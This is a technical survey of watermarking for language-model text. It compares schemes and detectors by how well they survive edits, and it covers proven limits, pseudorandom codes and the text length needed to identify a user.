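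Alignment takes a lot of computation, though. For a text of $m$ tokens, a key of $n$ numbers and blocks of $k$ tokens, the work grows as $mnk^2$. With 200 tokens, 256 key numbers and blocks of 50, that is about 128 million steps. The detector then repeats the search with random keys to see how well the text matches by chance. With $R$ random keys, the smallest false-positive rate it can certify is $1/(R+1)$, so a rate of 1% takes 99 random keys and a rate of one in a million takes 999,999. A longer key lets the provider answer more prompts without reusing numbers, but it also increases the work.

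Alignment does not help when the text carried little evidence before it was edited. When Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, answered typical user requests, only about 25% of its replies could be detected at the 1% significance level. The median reply was about 100 tokens long.

*Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) uses edit distance to recover a message. The scheme expands a 24-bit message into a 127-bit codeword and writes one bit per token by favouring one half of the vocabulary or the other. The extractor reads 127 bits and looks for the nearest of all 16.8 million codewords. Any two codewords differ in at least 35 places, so the method can always correct up to 17 wrong bits. The split of the vocabulary depends on the previous token, so replacing a token scrambles two bits, and about one of them comes out wrong. The guarantee therefore covers replacing about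 13% of the tokens, if the model wrote every bit correctly. Measuring nearness by edit distance made the scheme more resilient to deletions and light paraphrase, but insertions remained difficult. The list of codewords takes 256 MB, and a 32-bit message would need 64 GB.

A detector could also ignore token order. Zhao (2026), in *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models*, does this for models that fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. The sampler steers a keyed sum over the whole text, with one term per token, towards a secret target. Reordering leaves the sum unchanged and an edit alters only a few terms, so Zhao proves that the score degrades linearly with the number of edits. The method needs probabilities for all the unfilled positions during generation, which an ordinary language model does not provide.

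### Detectors that expect edits

The methods above change how the watermark is embedded. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Gumbel-max method and changes the detector. The paper first tests the usual detector, which sums the token scores, on 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B with a 1% false positive rate. That detector caught 87.8% of the unedited texts, 64.7% after a program replaced 5% of the tokens with synonyms, and 30.2% when the program replaced the 5% of tokens that carried the strongest evidence.

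Only someone with the key could identify exactly those tokens. But the most surprising words usually have very high keyed numbers, so an editor without the key who replaced them would change many of the same tokens.

One model treats an edited text as a mixture in which each token either still carries signal, with probability $s$, or is noise. When a detector sums the token scores, noise from hundreds of uninformative tokens can hide the signal from the few that still carry it. The same work replaces the sum with the truncated goodness-of-fit test (Tr-GoF), which first turns each token's keyed number $R$ into a p-value, $1 - R$. In unmarked text, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test compares the actual spread with an even one at every cut-off and takes the largest discrepancy, ignoring the most extreme values because they make the result unstable.

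Suppose 400 edited tokens include 12 with p-values below 0.01, when chance would give 4 on average, and the others look ordinary. Fewer than one in a thousand unmarked texts of this length would have 12 or more such tokens. The eight extra tokens raise the usual sum by only about 37, and its standard deviation is 20, so a detector based on the sum would not flag this text at the 1% level. Tr-GoF loses some of its advantage by testing many cut-offs, but it doesn't require knowing in advance how much of the text survived.

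The theory concerns long texts in which both the surviving share $s$ and the freedom of the model are small. Let $u$ be the probability that the model leaves for all tokens other than its favourite. If $s$ shrinks as $n^{-p}$ and $u$ as $n^{-q}$ with the length $n$, no test can work when $q + 2p > 1$. Tr-GoF works right up to that boundary, whereas the best possible sum of scores stops at $q + p = 1/2$. Written as lengths and without constants, the two boundaries are

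$$n \approx \frac{1}{s^2 u} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{s^2 u^2}.$$

With half the positions intact and $u = 0.1$, these come to 40 and 400 tokens. Both are proportional to $1/s^2$, so a better test needs far fewer tokens on predictable text, but the number still quadruples when the intact share halves. In experiments with OPT-1.3B, Tr-GoF detected more edited text than the sum-based tests did, and the gain was larger for targeted replacements than for random synonyms.

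*Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) corrects part of this account. If an edit changes a word's context, the detector computes fresh random numbers for that position, and the result is pure noise. But if the context is intact and only the word is new, the detector recomputes the same numbers that were used to choose the original word. The new word wasn't chosen, so its number tends to be low.

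In a Gumbel-max text, a noise token scores 1 on average. A replacement to which the model had given a probability of one half averages only 0.5, while a very unlikely replacement averages almost 1, since it could have lost even with a high random number. Replacing a word with the model's own next choice therefore subtracts evidence, and the survival formula somewhat overestimates how well the watermark survives such edits. With a green list, a replacement can be either more or less likely than chance to be green. When half the vocabulary is green and the bonus is 2, Ye's worst case gives a replacement a 14% chance of being green instead of 50%, provided that the model never gives any token a probability above 0.8.

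Ye applies this to the share of documents in a collection that came from a watermarked model. Counting flagged documents does not give that share, because the detector misses some marked documents, and how many depends on how heavily people edited them. With no assumption about editing, the share could be as high as 100%, since a marked document can be edited until it looks exactly like a human-written one. Ye therefore asks the user for three limits: the smallest share of positions that keep their signal, the largest share of tokens replaced in place, and the highest probability the model gives to any single token.

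In trials with text from OPT-1.3B and Qwen3-1.7B, the range was about 14% to 38% when the true share was 20%. The lower end requires only an accurate false-positive rate. The upper end depends on the three limits, which nobody can estimate from the collection itself, so Ye recommends reporting the upper end for several choices of those limits.

A larger collection of documents can make the bounds less reliable when the assumed false-positive rate is wrong. In a simulation, an error of 0.01 in that rate did no harm with 2,000 documents, but with 100,000 the bounds missed the true share because the allowance for sampling error had become too small to cover the error in the rate. Human-written documents that Ye scored under three keys showed no robust departure from the theoretical rate, but the largest deviation was comparable to the error in the simulation.

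### What recent schemes survive

In *RMCW*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a scheme that needs neither context nor a known position. The key sorts the vocabulary into 17 fixed bins. A secret polynomial in two variables, of degree at most 3 and with arithmetic modulo 17, fills a 17-by-17 grid with bin numbers. Coding theorists call a grid filled this way a Reed–Muller codeword. The grid, read row by row, gives the target bin for each successive token. The program adds 5 to the logits of the tokens in the target bin, which multiplies their odds by about 150.

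The values along any straight line through the grid follow a polynomial in one variable, again of degree at most 3. The detector takes windows of 12 tokens, either adjacent or evenly spaced, and checks whether some polynomial of that degree fits at least 10 of them. About one random window in 400,000 passes. Moving the starting point along the line doesn't raise the polynomial's degree, so a window of adjacent tokens still passes after someone deletes everything before it. If each symbol is wrong with probability 0.3, about 25% of the windows that follow a line still pass, and at 0.5 about 2% do, which is far more than chance.

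Wang and colleagues tested news text of up to 500 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a false positive rate of 1%. They detected 95.1% of texts after replacing up to 30% of the words with synonyms, and 86.6% after replacing up to 50%. Deleting words at random reduced detection more, to 90.0% after 20% deletion and 39.1% after 50%, because each gap breaks every window that spans it. When they instead removed half of the text in whole sentences or paragraphs, they detected 98.1%.

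The scheme needs a lot of text. At the same false-positive rate, it detected 55.5% of unedited 100-token texts and 87.6% of unedited 200-token texts. The strong bias also makes the model worse at programming. The model solved 46.7% of a set of short Python problems without the watermark and 34.5% with it, about the same as with an ordinary green list.

WeaveMark, the scheme of Park and colleagues, embeds a recoverable message in text. An error-correcting code first expands the message from 16 bits to 32. At each token, ten successive layers each split the vocabulary in two and shift probability towards one half. The message bit and a keyed coin flip together determine which half, so on average no token's probability changes. During extraction, each layer provides one vote on one bit. WeaveMark spreads a token's ten votes over several bits, whereas BiMark, an earlier scheme of the same type,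 uses all ten for a single bit.

WeaveMark also keeps the margin of each bit's vote. A bit decided 100 to 0 counts far more than one decided 100 to 99, and the extractor chooses the codeword that agrees best with all the margins together.

On 200-token texts from Llama-3-8B with 10% of the tokens replaced by synonyms, WeaveMark recovered the full 16-bit message from 86.0% of texts and BiMark from 30.7%. At 20% replacement, these rates fell to 44.2% and 6.6%. At 30%, WeaveMark recovered 7.1%, less than the 9.6% for the RSBH scheme, which uses a context of one token and a stronger bias that lowers text quality. Longer messages were recovered less often, with WeaveMark recovering 32-bit messages from 32.1% of texts at 10% replacement.

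These recovery rates have no false-positive rate, because the extractor returns a message for every text, marked or not. Park and colleagues test for the mark separately, using two of the ten layers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this test works about as well as BiMark's. But it leaves only eight layers for the message, which lowers recovery of 32 bits from unedited 200-token texts from 89.8% to 71.2%.

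The table collects some of the results for synonym replacement.

| Scheme and test | Text | Replacement | False positives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, Li, Ruan and colleagues | 400 tokens, OPT-1.3B | 5% of tokens | 1% | 64.7% detected |
| Gumbel-max, Wang and colleagues | up to 500 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B | up to 50% of words | 1% | 21.1% detected |
| Green list, Wang and colleagues | up to 500 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B | up to 50% of words | 1% | 69.5% detected |
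| Reed–Muller, Wang and colleagues | up to 500 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B | up to 50% of words | 1% | 86.6% detected |
| WeaveMark, Park and colleagues | 200 tokens, Llama-3-8B | 10% of tokens | not applicable | 86.0% of 16-bit messages recovered |

The last two rows have almost the same percentage, but they cannot be ranked against each other because the schemes do different tasks and the edit rates measure different things. The Reed–Muller scheme gives a yes-or-no result from up to 500 tokens, while WeaveMark identifies one of 65,536 possible messages from 200 tokens. Wang and colleagues' 50% is an upper limit on the share of words replaced, and the program can replace only words for which it finds a synonym. Park and colleagues give a share of tokens, and one word may contain several.

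The same scheme at the same false-positive rate gives different results on different models. The Reed–Muller scheme detected 99.8% of unedited news texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 87.1% of those from OPT-1.3B. Test conditions also vary between papers. *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports detection at 0.1% false positives after replacing 5–20% of tokens, a stricter threshold and a milder edit than in the Reed–Muller tests.

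Comparisons within one experiment are safer, but they hold only for the edit tested. Wang and colleagues tested a green list with a context of one token and a bonus of 2, much smaller than the Reed–Muller scheme's 5. The green list did worse than the Reed–Muller scheme after synonym replacement, but after random deletion of 20% of the words it detected 98.2% of texts, compared with 90.0% for the Reed–Muller scheme.

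## How large a share of a text can change before every watermark fails?

The best schemes in the tests above still detected most texts after a program had replaced up to half of the words. Beyond some share of changes, though, no scheme can work. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, calculate that share. They treat a mark as a string of symbols from an alphabet of $q$ symbols, and prove that no scheme with a low false-positive rate can survive independent random changes to more than a share

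$$1 - \frac{1}{q}$$

of those symbols. For a mark written in bits, the ceiling is one half.

### Why the ceiling exists

In the proof, an editor who knows nothing about the key replaces every symbol with one drawn uniformly at random from the alphabet of $q$ symbols. The new symbol equals the old one with probability $1/q$, so the editor changes a share of about $1 - 1/q$ of the symbols. In a string of 1,000 bits, that is about 500 changes, with a standard deviation of about 16. The result is a random string independent of the key, so the detector flags it exactly as often as it flags random unmarked strings, which for a useful detector is almost never.

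Even a detector that wrongly flags half of all unmarked strings would miss about half of the marked ones after this attack. This holds regardless of computing power and applies to detectors that know the prompt.

A simple construction gets arbitrarily close to the ceiling. The key is a random string, which also serves as the marked content, and the detector flags any string that differs from it in few enough places. With 10,000 bits, an unrelated string differs from the key in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50. If the detector flags every string that differs in at most 4,800 places, it wrongly flags about 3 unrelated strings in 100,000, and the watermark survives changes to any 4,800 bits. Longer strings allow a threshold closer to half. The scheme is impractical because it produces the same output every time, but it shows that the ceiling cannot be lowered.

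The theorem's ceiling is a share of the code's symbols, whereas an editor changes words. If every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 is its own symbol, the ceiling is 99.998%, and an editor who changed that much would turn the text into gibberish. Many schemes instead write one bit per token, for instance by hashing the token to 0 or 1. The ceiling is then half of the bits, but a randomly chosen replacement has the same bit as the original half the time, so the editor would have to replace nearly every token to reach it. In images, a small edit can change many bits. Francati and colleagues flipped about half of the bits of one published watermark by trimming a narrow border and resizing the picture.

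The ceiling also includes errors made before any editing. A language model often has little choice about the next word and may then write the wrong symbol itself.

### How a codeword gets into a text

Cryptographers have studied these limits mainly through pseudorandom codes, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024. A pseudorandom code is an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can recognise a codeword even after part of it has changed, and will almost never mistake an unrelated string for one.

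Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* how a codeword steers a model that writes bits. The watermarking program first uses the key to draw a fresh codeword. Suppose the model gives probability $p$ to the next bit being 1, and let $m$ be the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. The program writes 1 with probability $p + m$ if the codeword has a 1 at this position, and with probability $p - m$ if it has a 0. The codeword's bits look like fair coin flips, so on average the program still writes 1 with probability $p$.

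When $p$ is one half, the text copies the codeword exactly. When $p$ is 0.9, the program always writes 1 for a codeword bit of 1, but it also writes 1 for 80% of the codeword bits that are 0, so 40% of the text's bits are wrong before anyone edits them. An editor who knew which bits were right could reach the 50% ceiling by flipping another 10% of all the bits, but one who flips bits at random would still have to flip half.

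The detector reads the bits from the text and tries to decode them from every starting point, since an excerpt may begin anywhere. It needs neither the model nor the prompt.

Because every response uses a fresh codeword, no efficient program can tell marked from ordinary output, even after many requests. Cryptographers call such a mark undetectable. In practice, this is stronger than being distortion-free, which concerns a single response. Golowich and Moitra (2025) point out in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* that a key sequence with $L$ starting points can give at most $L$ different answers to a prompt, and that a repeat is expected after about $\sqrt{L}$ requests. For a sequence of 256 numbers, that is 16 requests.

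### Why one insertion defeats a parity check

In Christ and Gunn's code, the key is a list of parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions whose bits add up to an even number in every codeword, apart from some deliberate noise. In a random string, half of the checks hold. In a damaged codeword, slightly more than half do. If each bit is wrong with probability $e$, independently, a check on $t$ positions holds with probability

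$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-2e)^t}{2}.$$

If each check covers three positions and a quarter of the bits are wrong, 56% of the checks hold. If 40% of the bits are wrong, only 50.4% hold, and the detector needs about 250,000 checks to distinguish that from chance by four standard deviations. Larger checks are harder for an outsider to find by trial and error, but the share that holds falls toward 50% much faster as errors increase, so designers limit each check to about $\log n$ positions in a codeword of $n$ bits.

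Replacing one bit affects only the checks that contain it, but inserting one does far more damage because it shifts every later bit. Suppose a check covers positions 12, 340 and 871, and someone inserts a bit at position 500. The bit at 871 moves to 872, so the detector adds an unrelated bit to the other two, and the check holds only half the time. An insertion halfway through the codeword leaves intact only the checks entirely in the first half, which is one in eight for checks on three positions and about one in a thousand for checks on ten. The detector can start reading one place later to recover the checks entirely in the second half, but after a few dozen scattered insertions hardly any check survives at any starting point.

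The alignment search of Kuditipudi and colleagues does not help with pseudorandom codes, because it aligns the text with a fixed key sequence. A pseudorandom code uses a new codeword for each response, and the detector does not have that codeword.

Coding theorists normally solve the problem by labelling each symbol with an entry from a synchronisation string, so the decoder can work out where each symbol belongs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, explain why this fails for a hidden mark. If the labels are the same in every codeword, an observer will notice the repetition. If they are random, the encoder has to get them to the decoder through the edited text, which already requires a code that survives edits.

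### Codes that survive edits

Christ and Gunn could handle deletions only when each position is deleted independently at random. Their proof also assumes that the model's own errors occur independently with a fixed probability. Golowich and Moitra object that earlier words strongly influence later ones in real language.

Golowich and Moitra instead start from a binary code that survives replacements and use a much larger alphabet, in which each symbol names a position in the binary codeword. Inserting or deleting a symbol then doesn't change what the others mean. The resulting watermark survives edits to a constant share of the text, however long the text is, even if an adversary chooses the edits. The alphabet has to grow with the security parameter $\lambda$, which sets how hard the scheme is to break. The text also needs a fixed fraction of the maximum possible entropy. For a vocabulary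 of 50,000 that maximum is 15.6 bits per token, whereas Christ and colleagues estimate that realistic text has about one bit per word.

The December 2025 codes of Christ and colleagues reduce the alphabet to two symbols. The encoder picks a random polynomial of low degree and evaluates it at $n$ points to get a Reed–Solomon codeword. It adds some random errors, shuffles the positions and relabels the symbols at each position. The shuffle and relabellings are secret and stay the same for every codeword. The encoder then picks positions at random and writes each one's address and symbol in binary.

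The decoder looks at every stretch of text long enough to hold one address and one symbol. It lists the address–symbol pairs that a few edits could have turned into that stretch, which gives several candidate symbols for each position. Then it searches for a low-degree polynomial that passes through candidates at many positions. Most candidates are wrong, but wrong ones are very unlikely to fit a common polynomial. Christ and colleagues prove that the code survives any edits to at most 1 bit in 400, even if the editor has the key and unlimited computing power.

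Its secrecy depends on the permuted codes conjecture, that noisy codewords scrambled in this way look random. Some assumption of this kind is needed, because cryptographers have shown that generic tools such as ordinary public-key encryption are not enough to build pseudorandom codes. The conjecture follows from an older one about "permuted puzzles", and Christ and colleagues found that it fails for some codes without the noise, the shuffle or the relabelling. They also prove that a small number of scrambled codewords really are close to random, but only for codes with small alphabets. That proof doesn't cover the construction that survives edits, which uses Reed–Solomon codes with a large alphabet before converting to binary.

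This code uses the same secret key to write and read the mark. A public-key code has a writing key that anyone may have and a separate secret key for reading, so many companies could add the same mark without being able to detect it.

In May 2026 Huang, Li and colleagues found a way to turn any code that survives enough replacements into one that survives edits, and the method works with public keys. The detector makes a randomised copy of the received text. At each step it copies the current bit, and a seeded coin flip decides whether it moves to the next bit or stays. If two texts differ by one inserted bit, the two copying processes fall out of step, drift at random and eventually realign, after which the copies agree. With $k$ edits, the two copies differ in at most about $k^2$ places with reasonable probability. The encoder runs the copying in reverse, which forces it to alter up to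 a quarter of the codeword's bits, so the original code must survive slightly more replacements than that.

Because of the square, a code that survives a constant share of wrong bits in $n$ places now survives only about $\sqrt{n}$ edits. Huang, Li and colleagues recover part of the loss by writing many independent blocks, of which the detector needs to decode only one. That raises the number of edits the watermark survives to $n^{1-c}$ for any fixed $c$ above zero, but the share $n^{-c}$ still shrinks as the text grows. With $c = 0.25$ and ignoring constants, the share is 10% for a text of 10,000 bits and 1% for a text of 100 million.

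The new codes also have a higher rate, which is the number of message symbols per codeword symbol. Earlier edit-resistant codes could only show that a mark was present, while the new ones reach a rate close to one half in binary and close to 1 over larger alphabets. But these rates apply to the codewords, not to the text that a model writes from them. If the model gets 40% of the bits wrong at random, Shannon's capacity formula allows at most 0.03 message bits per bit of text, whatever the code, so a code with a rate near one half can't be decoded reliably.

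| Code | Alphabet | Edits it survives | Key for writing | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn, 2024 | Binary | Constant share, random replacements and deletions only | Public or secret | Noisy linear equations are hard to solve (learning parity with noise) |
| Golowich and Moitra | Grows with $\lambda$ | Constant share | Public or secret | Some functions of a few input bits look random |
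| Christ and colleagues, 2025 | Binary | Constant share | Secret | Permuted codes conjecture |
| Huang, Li and colleagues, rate near 1/2 | Binary | Vanishing share | Public or secret | As for Christ and Gunn |
| Huang, Li and colleagues, rate near 1 | Fixed size | Vanishing share | Public or secret | As for Christ and Gunn |
| Huang, Li and colleagues, rate near 1 | Grows with $\lambda$ | Constant share | Public or secret | As for Golowich and Moitra |

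The guarantees also differ in what they assume the editor knows. Huang, Li and colleagues assume that the editor chooses the errors without seeing the key or the codeword, which is optimistic when the editor reads the text while changing it.

### One edit in ten million

The share of 1 in 400 applies to the bare code, but a watermarked text is already a badly damaged copy of a codeword. If the model's output has entropy on the order of $\alpha$ bits per binary token, the share of wrong bits can be as high as $1/2 - \alpha^2$. A code for text has to survive these errors as well as the editor's changes.

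Christ and colleagues therefore modify their code. When nearly half of the bits are wrong, too many address–symbol pairs look plausible, and part of the trouble is that the addresses take up as much room as the symbols. The new version attaches many symbols to each address. It survives a share $1/2 - p$ of replacements together with a share of edits of order $p^3$. Setting $p = \alpha^2$ gives $\alpha^6$. A further factor of $\alpha$ comes in because only about a share $\alpha$ of the blocks may have enough entropy to carry the mark, and the editor can concentrate on those. The guarantee for text is then a share of edits of order

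$$\alpha^7,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. At $\alpha = 0.1$ that is one edit in ten million, before constants. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 16 bits, so ten million bits come to about 625,000 tokens, or roughly five novels.

The formal theorem needs $8\alpha$ bits of entropy per binary token, and a fair coin provides only one bit, so $\alpha$ has to stay below 1/8. Even for a model that only flips coins, the guaranteed share of edits is at most about one in two million. Ordinary text has about one bit of entropy per 16-bit token, if we take a word as a token. That gives $\alpha = 1/128$ and a guaranteed share of about one in 560 trillion.

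Detection takes time $\lambda^{O(1/\alpha^4)}$ because each address has $8/\alpha^4$ symbols attached to it, or 80,000 at $\alpha = 0.1$. This is polynomial time for any fixed $\alpha$, but too slow for any computer to run.

The proof guarantees these figures against the worst possible edits by someone who holds the key. The code may well survive more, and almost certainly would against an ordinary editor. The less secret scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues withstood far heavier random corruption. But a provider who wants proof of both secrecy and resistance to edits has very few options for edit rates between one in ten million and the ceiling of one half. Christ and colleagues list the exponent and the running time as open problems.

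### Text with little entropy

Much of the loss comes from converting tokens to binary, which spreads a little entropy over many bits. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) avoids the conversion by hashing each token to a single bit. At each step, the scheme draws two candidate tokens from the model and writes the one whose hash bit matches the codeword's bit. If both candidates have the same hash bit, it writes either one. The codeword's bits look random, so each token still appears with the model's own probability.

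Suppose the model gives no token a probability above one half, so there is at least one bit of entropy. The two candidates then differ at least half of the time, and two different tokens have different hash bits half of the time. The program can therefore choose the right bit in at least a quarter of cases and is right by luck in half of the others, so it is right at least 5/8 of the time. If only a share $\delta$ of the tokens has this much entropy, the error rate is about $1/2 - \delta/8$. With $\delta = 0.2$, 47.5% of the bits the decoder receives are wrong.

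Mazor and colleagues use one hash function per block as a compromise. A new function for each token would keep the errors independent, but after one insertion the detector could no longer match functions to tokens. A single function for all text would always give a common word the same bit. With one function per block, if the model keeps choosing between the same two words, the block carries the whole codeword if its function gives those words different bits, and nothing otherwise. Other blocks use different functions, and the detector needs only one block that carries the codeword.

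The scheme survives random replacement of fewer than half the tokens. Only the positions where the program had a real choice carry evidence. Replacing a token there can at worst turn a right bit into a wrong one, so most of these bits stay right as long as fewer than half change. At all other positions, a bit is right only by chance, both before and after replacement.

When each token has one bit of entropy, no scheme can tolerate changes to more than half of the tokens. Mazor and colleagues give the example of a model that writes $2L$ tokens, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing at most $L$ tokens, an editor can reach at least half of the sequences the model could have written, so either the editor can remove the mark or the detector flags at least half of all random sequences. The limit is the same as for a binary alphabet even if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, because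 the model never writes the other 49,998.

The same reasoning shows that watermarks fail after fewer changes when most words are forced. Suppose a share $\delta$ of the tokens are free choices between two words, each independent of the others, and the rest are certain. An editor who remakes every free choice by flipping a coin changes about $\delta/2$ of the tokens and leaves no trace of the key. At $\delta = 0.1$, that is 5% of the tokens. The editor has to know where the free choices are, which in practice requires access to a similar model.

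Mazor and colleagues use the same December 2025 code and guarantee that the watermark survives adversarially chosen edits to a share of the text of order $\delta^4$. With $\delta = 0.1$, that is one edit in 10,000, ignoring constant factors, while the ceiling is 1 in 20. The bounds $\delta^4$ and $\alpha^7$ can't be compared directly, because $\delta$ is a share of tokens and $\alpha$ is an average entropy per bit. The exponent on $\delta$ is smaller because the surplus of correct bits is proportional to $\delta$ but to the square of $\alpha$.

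Random deletions are harder to handle than replacements. Mazor and colleagues can tolerate the deletion of almost any share of the tokens, but only if the combined errors from the model and the editor look like independent coin flips. They call prompts with this property natural, and acknowledge that real language rarely has it. The "emoji attack" is an extreme example of a prompt without it. A user asks the model to write an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. The emojis make up half of the tokens, have no entropy, and appear at regular positions.

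### What a public-key code still lacks

No one has built a public-key code over a small, fixed alphabet that survives a constant share of edits chosen by an adversary, and the three existing approaches fail for different reasons. Addresses in the style of Golowich and Moitra need an alphabet that grows with the security parameter. The randomised copying of Huang, Li and colleagues turns $k$ edits into about $k^2$ errors, a loss they note is inherent to the method. The encoder of Christ and colleagues uses the secret shuffle and relabellings. A public writing key would have to reveal these, and the conjecture that protects the code would then no longer apply.

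Huang, Li and colleagues suggest looking for either a new conversion from edits to replacements that multiplies the errors far less, or a hardness assumption that leads directly to a public-key code for edits. Nobody has yet proposed a convincing assumption of this kind.

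## Does it take a longer text to name the source after edits?

Nobody has established how many tokens it takes to name the source of an edited text. For unedited text from a distortion-free scheme, it takes about $\log N/h$ tokens for $N$ users, but the decoder behind that result fails after a single changed word. Li and colleagues call the edited case the sharpest open problem their framework raises. A decoder that tolerates edits might also need only $\log N/h$ tokens, or it might need the larger $\log N/r_2$, where $r_2$ is the collision rate.

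### Why tolerating edits might cost more

The exact decoder can rely on the author's key fitting an unedited text perfectly. One variant avoids false accusations altogether by naming a user only when exactly one registered key fits. Because the author's key always fits an unedited text, an innocent key can never be the only match. After one word is replaced, the author's key no longer fits, and an innocent key could be the only match.

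A tolerant decoder therefore has to accept keys that reproduce most of the text. But innocent keys also reproduce much of it, mainly the predictable tokens. If each token is a flip of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, an unrelated key agrees with the text on 82% of the flips. The collision rate is defined from this kind of chance agreement, so an analysis that counts nearly matching keys gives $r_2$ again.

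Li and colleagues do not prove whether naming the source takes a longer text after edits. Editing cannot add information about the user, so $\log N/h$ remains a lower bound on the length, but they have neither a decoder that reaches it on edited text nor a proof that such a decoder is impossible. Gilani and colleagues derive how much of a message a distortion-free scheme can carry per token, but their evidence on word substitution is experimental.

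### A floor for random replacements

The cost is easiest to bound for random edits. Suppose an editor replaces each token with probability $\varepsilon$, without regard to the key or the original word, and suppose the model's tokens are independent of one another. Now give the decoder a list of the replaced positions. Those positions carry nothing about the user, and each of the others carries at most $h$ nats on average, so the text keeps at most

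$$(1-\varepsilon)h$$

nats per token. A decoder without the list cannot do better. This floor, like the decoder described below, is a short calculation from standard information theory and not a result of Li and colleagues.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* that a distortion-free detector with false-positive rate $\alpha$ misses at least a fraction $\sum_x (p(x)-\alpha)_+$ of marked texts. Deciding whether to name a given user is a detection test for that user's key with $\alpha = \delta/N$, so the tokens that survive editing must together have a surprisal of about $\ln(N/\delta)$, the same threshold as for unedited text.

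Naming the source among a billion users with $\delta = 0.001$ takes 27.6 nats. At GPT-2's entropy rate of 3.81 nats per token, with 30% of the tokens replaced, each token keeps at most 2.67 nats, so the text needs about 10.4 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 without edits.

Because real words depend on one another, a text can withstand edits better than the floor suggests. If a source writes every symbol twice and an editor replaces 30% of the tokens at random, both copies of a symbol disappear only 9% of the time, so 91% of the information survives instead of 70%. For real language, 10.4 tokens is therefore an estimate, and the strict minimum is still the length for unedited text.

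### A decoder for random replacements

A decoder can come close to this floor if it weighs each match by how surprising it is. Let $X_v$ be the text that user $v$'s key would have produced for the prompt, and let $W(Y \mid X)$ be the probability that random replacements turn $X$ into the text $Y$ at hand. The decoder gives each user the score

$$s_v = \ln \frac{W(Y \mid X_v)}{\sum_x p(x)\, W(Y \mid x)}$$

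and names a user only if the score exceeds $\ln(N/\delta)$.

For an innocent user, $X_v$ is a random draw from the model, independent of $Y$, so the fraction inside the logarithm averages exactly 1. A positive quantity with an average of 1 exceeds $N/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/N$. The risk for each innocent user is therefore the same as with the exact decoder, whatever the editor did, provided that the editor did not have that user's key.

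The author's score grows with the information that the edited text retains about the original. For independent tokens this is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)h - H_b(\varepsilon), \qquad H_b(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon),$$

nats per token, because not knowing whether the editor replaced a given token costs at most $H_b(\varepsilon)$. At 30% replacement the cost is 0.61 nats, which leaves at least 2.06 nats per token on GPT-2, or about 13.4 tokens for a billion users. Applying the collision rate to the surviving tokens would give 16.7.

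The effect of edits on the biased coin can be calculated exactly. If an editor replaces 10% of the flips with fresh ones, each flip keeps 0.244 of its 0.325 nats. To identify one of $2^{32}$ users, the decoder then needs about 91 flips, ignoring the allowance for $\delta$. The lower bound is 76 flips, and the collision rate would give 112 even without edits. So when replacements are random and their rate is known, a tolerant decoder does not need the longer text that the collision rate implies.

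This argument fails if the editor reads the text and chooses what to change. With the same coin, an editor who turns every head into a tail changes only about 10% of the flips and leaves a run of tails, which carries no information about the user, however long the text is. Neither $\log N/h$ nor $\log N/r_2$ gives the length needed against such an editor, so Mazor and colleagues define separate cases for random changes and for arbitrary changes to at most a fixed share of the text. With insertions and deletions, the decoder must also work out which token belongs to which position.

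### The constant and the search

The two candidate lengths differ by a factor of only about 1.6 on the models that Li and colleagues measured. That difference matters little as long as working schemes need a few hundred tokens.

Computation is a much larger obstacle. The exact decoder can run the language model once over the text and then check each key against the resulting probabilities. The tolerant decoder above needs $X_v$ for every user. Each key leads to a different text, so this decoder would have to run the model a billion times. Li and colleagues list an efficient extractor as a separate open requirement even for unedited text.

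### CertMark

*CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) uses longer texts than the theoretical minimum so that its search is computationally feasible. All users share one key, and each user's number is the message, which the scheme splits into chunks of up to 16 bits. At each step, a hash of the previous three tokens picks a chunk. The key, those three tokens and the chunk's value then seed a standard Gumbel-max draw of the next token. If the same three tokens have already appeared in the response, the scheme uses the position as the seed instead, and the token it draws carries no part of the message.

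A single response is distortion-free, but, as in other schemes with a fixed key, the same prompt and message always give the same text. Batorski and colleagues prove that adding a fresh random number to the seed would fix this, but they have not tested it.

The decoder restores alignment from the text itself, since the three preceding tokens determine which chunk each token belongs to. For each chunk, it tries every possible value, recomputes the number $u$ that each written token would have received, and adds up the usual Gumbel-max score. Identifying one of a billion users takes 30 bits. With these split into two chunks of 15, the decoder tries 65,536 values in total instead of a billion, but each chunk receives only about half of the tokens.

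A wrong value gives uniformly random numbers for any text, so its score is distributed like that of unmarked text. For a chunk of $k$ bits, the decoder takes the probability that a wrong value scores at least as high as the winner and multiplies it by the number of wrong values, $2^k-1$. It returns the winner if the product is at most a chosen level $\delta$ and abstains otherwise, so the chance of returning a wrong value is at most $\delta$.

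With an 8-bit chunk, 100 scored tokens and $\delta = 0.0001$, the winning value must score about 158, while a wrong value scores 100 on average. A passage needs about 90 nats of entropy to reach 158 on average, though 15 nats would be enough in principle.

### Allowing for foreign tokens

A second decoder also has the prompt and the model, which gives it the probability $p$ of each token. It can then give more weight to tokens that surprised the model. The evidence from one token is

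$$\ln\frac{1}{p} + \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\ln u.$$

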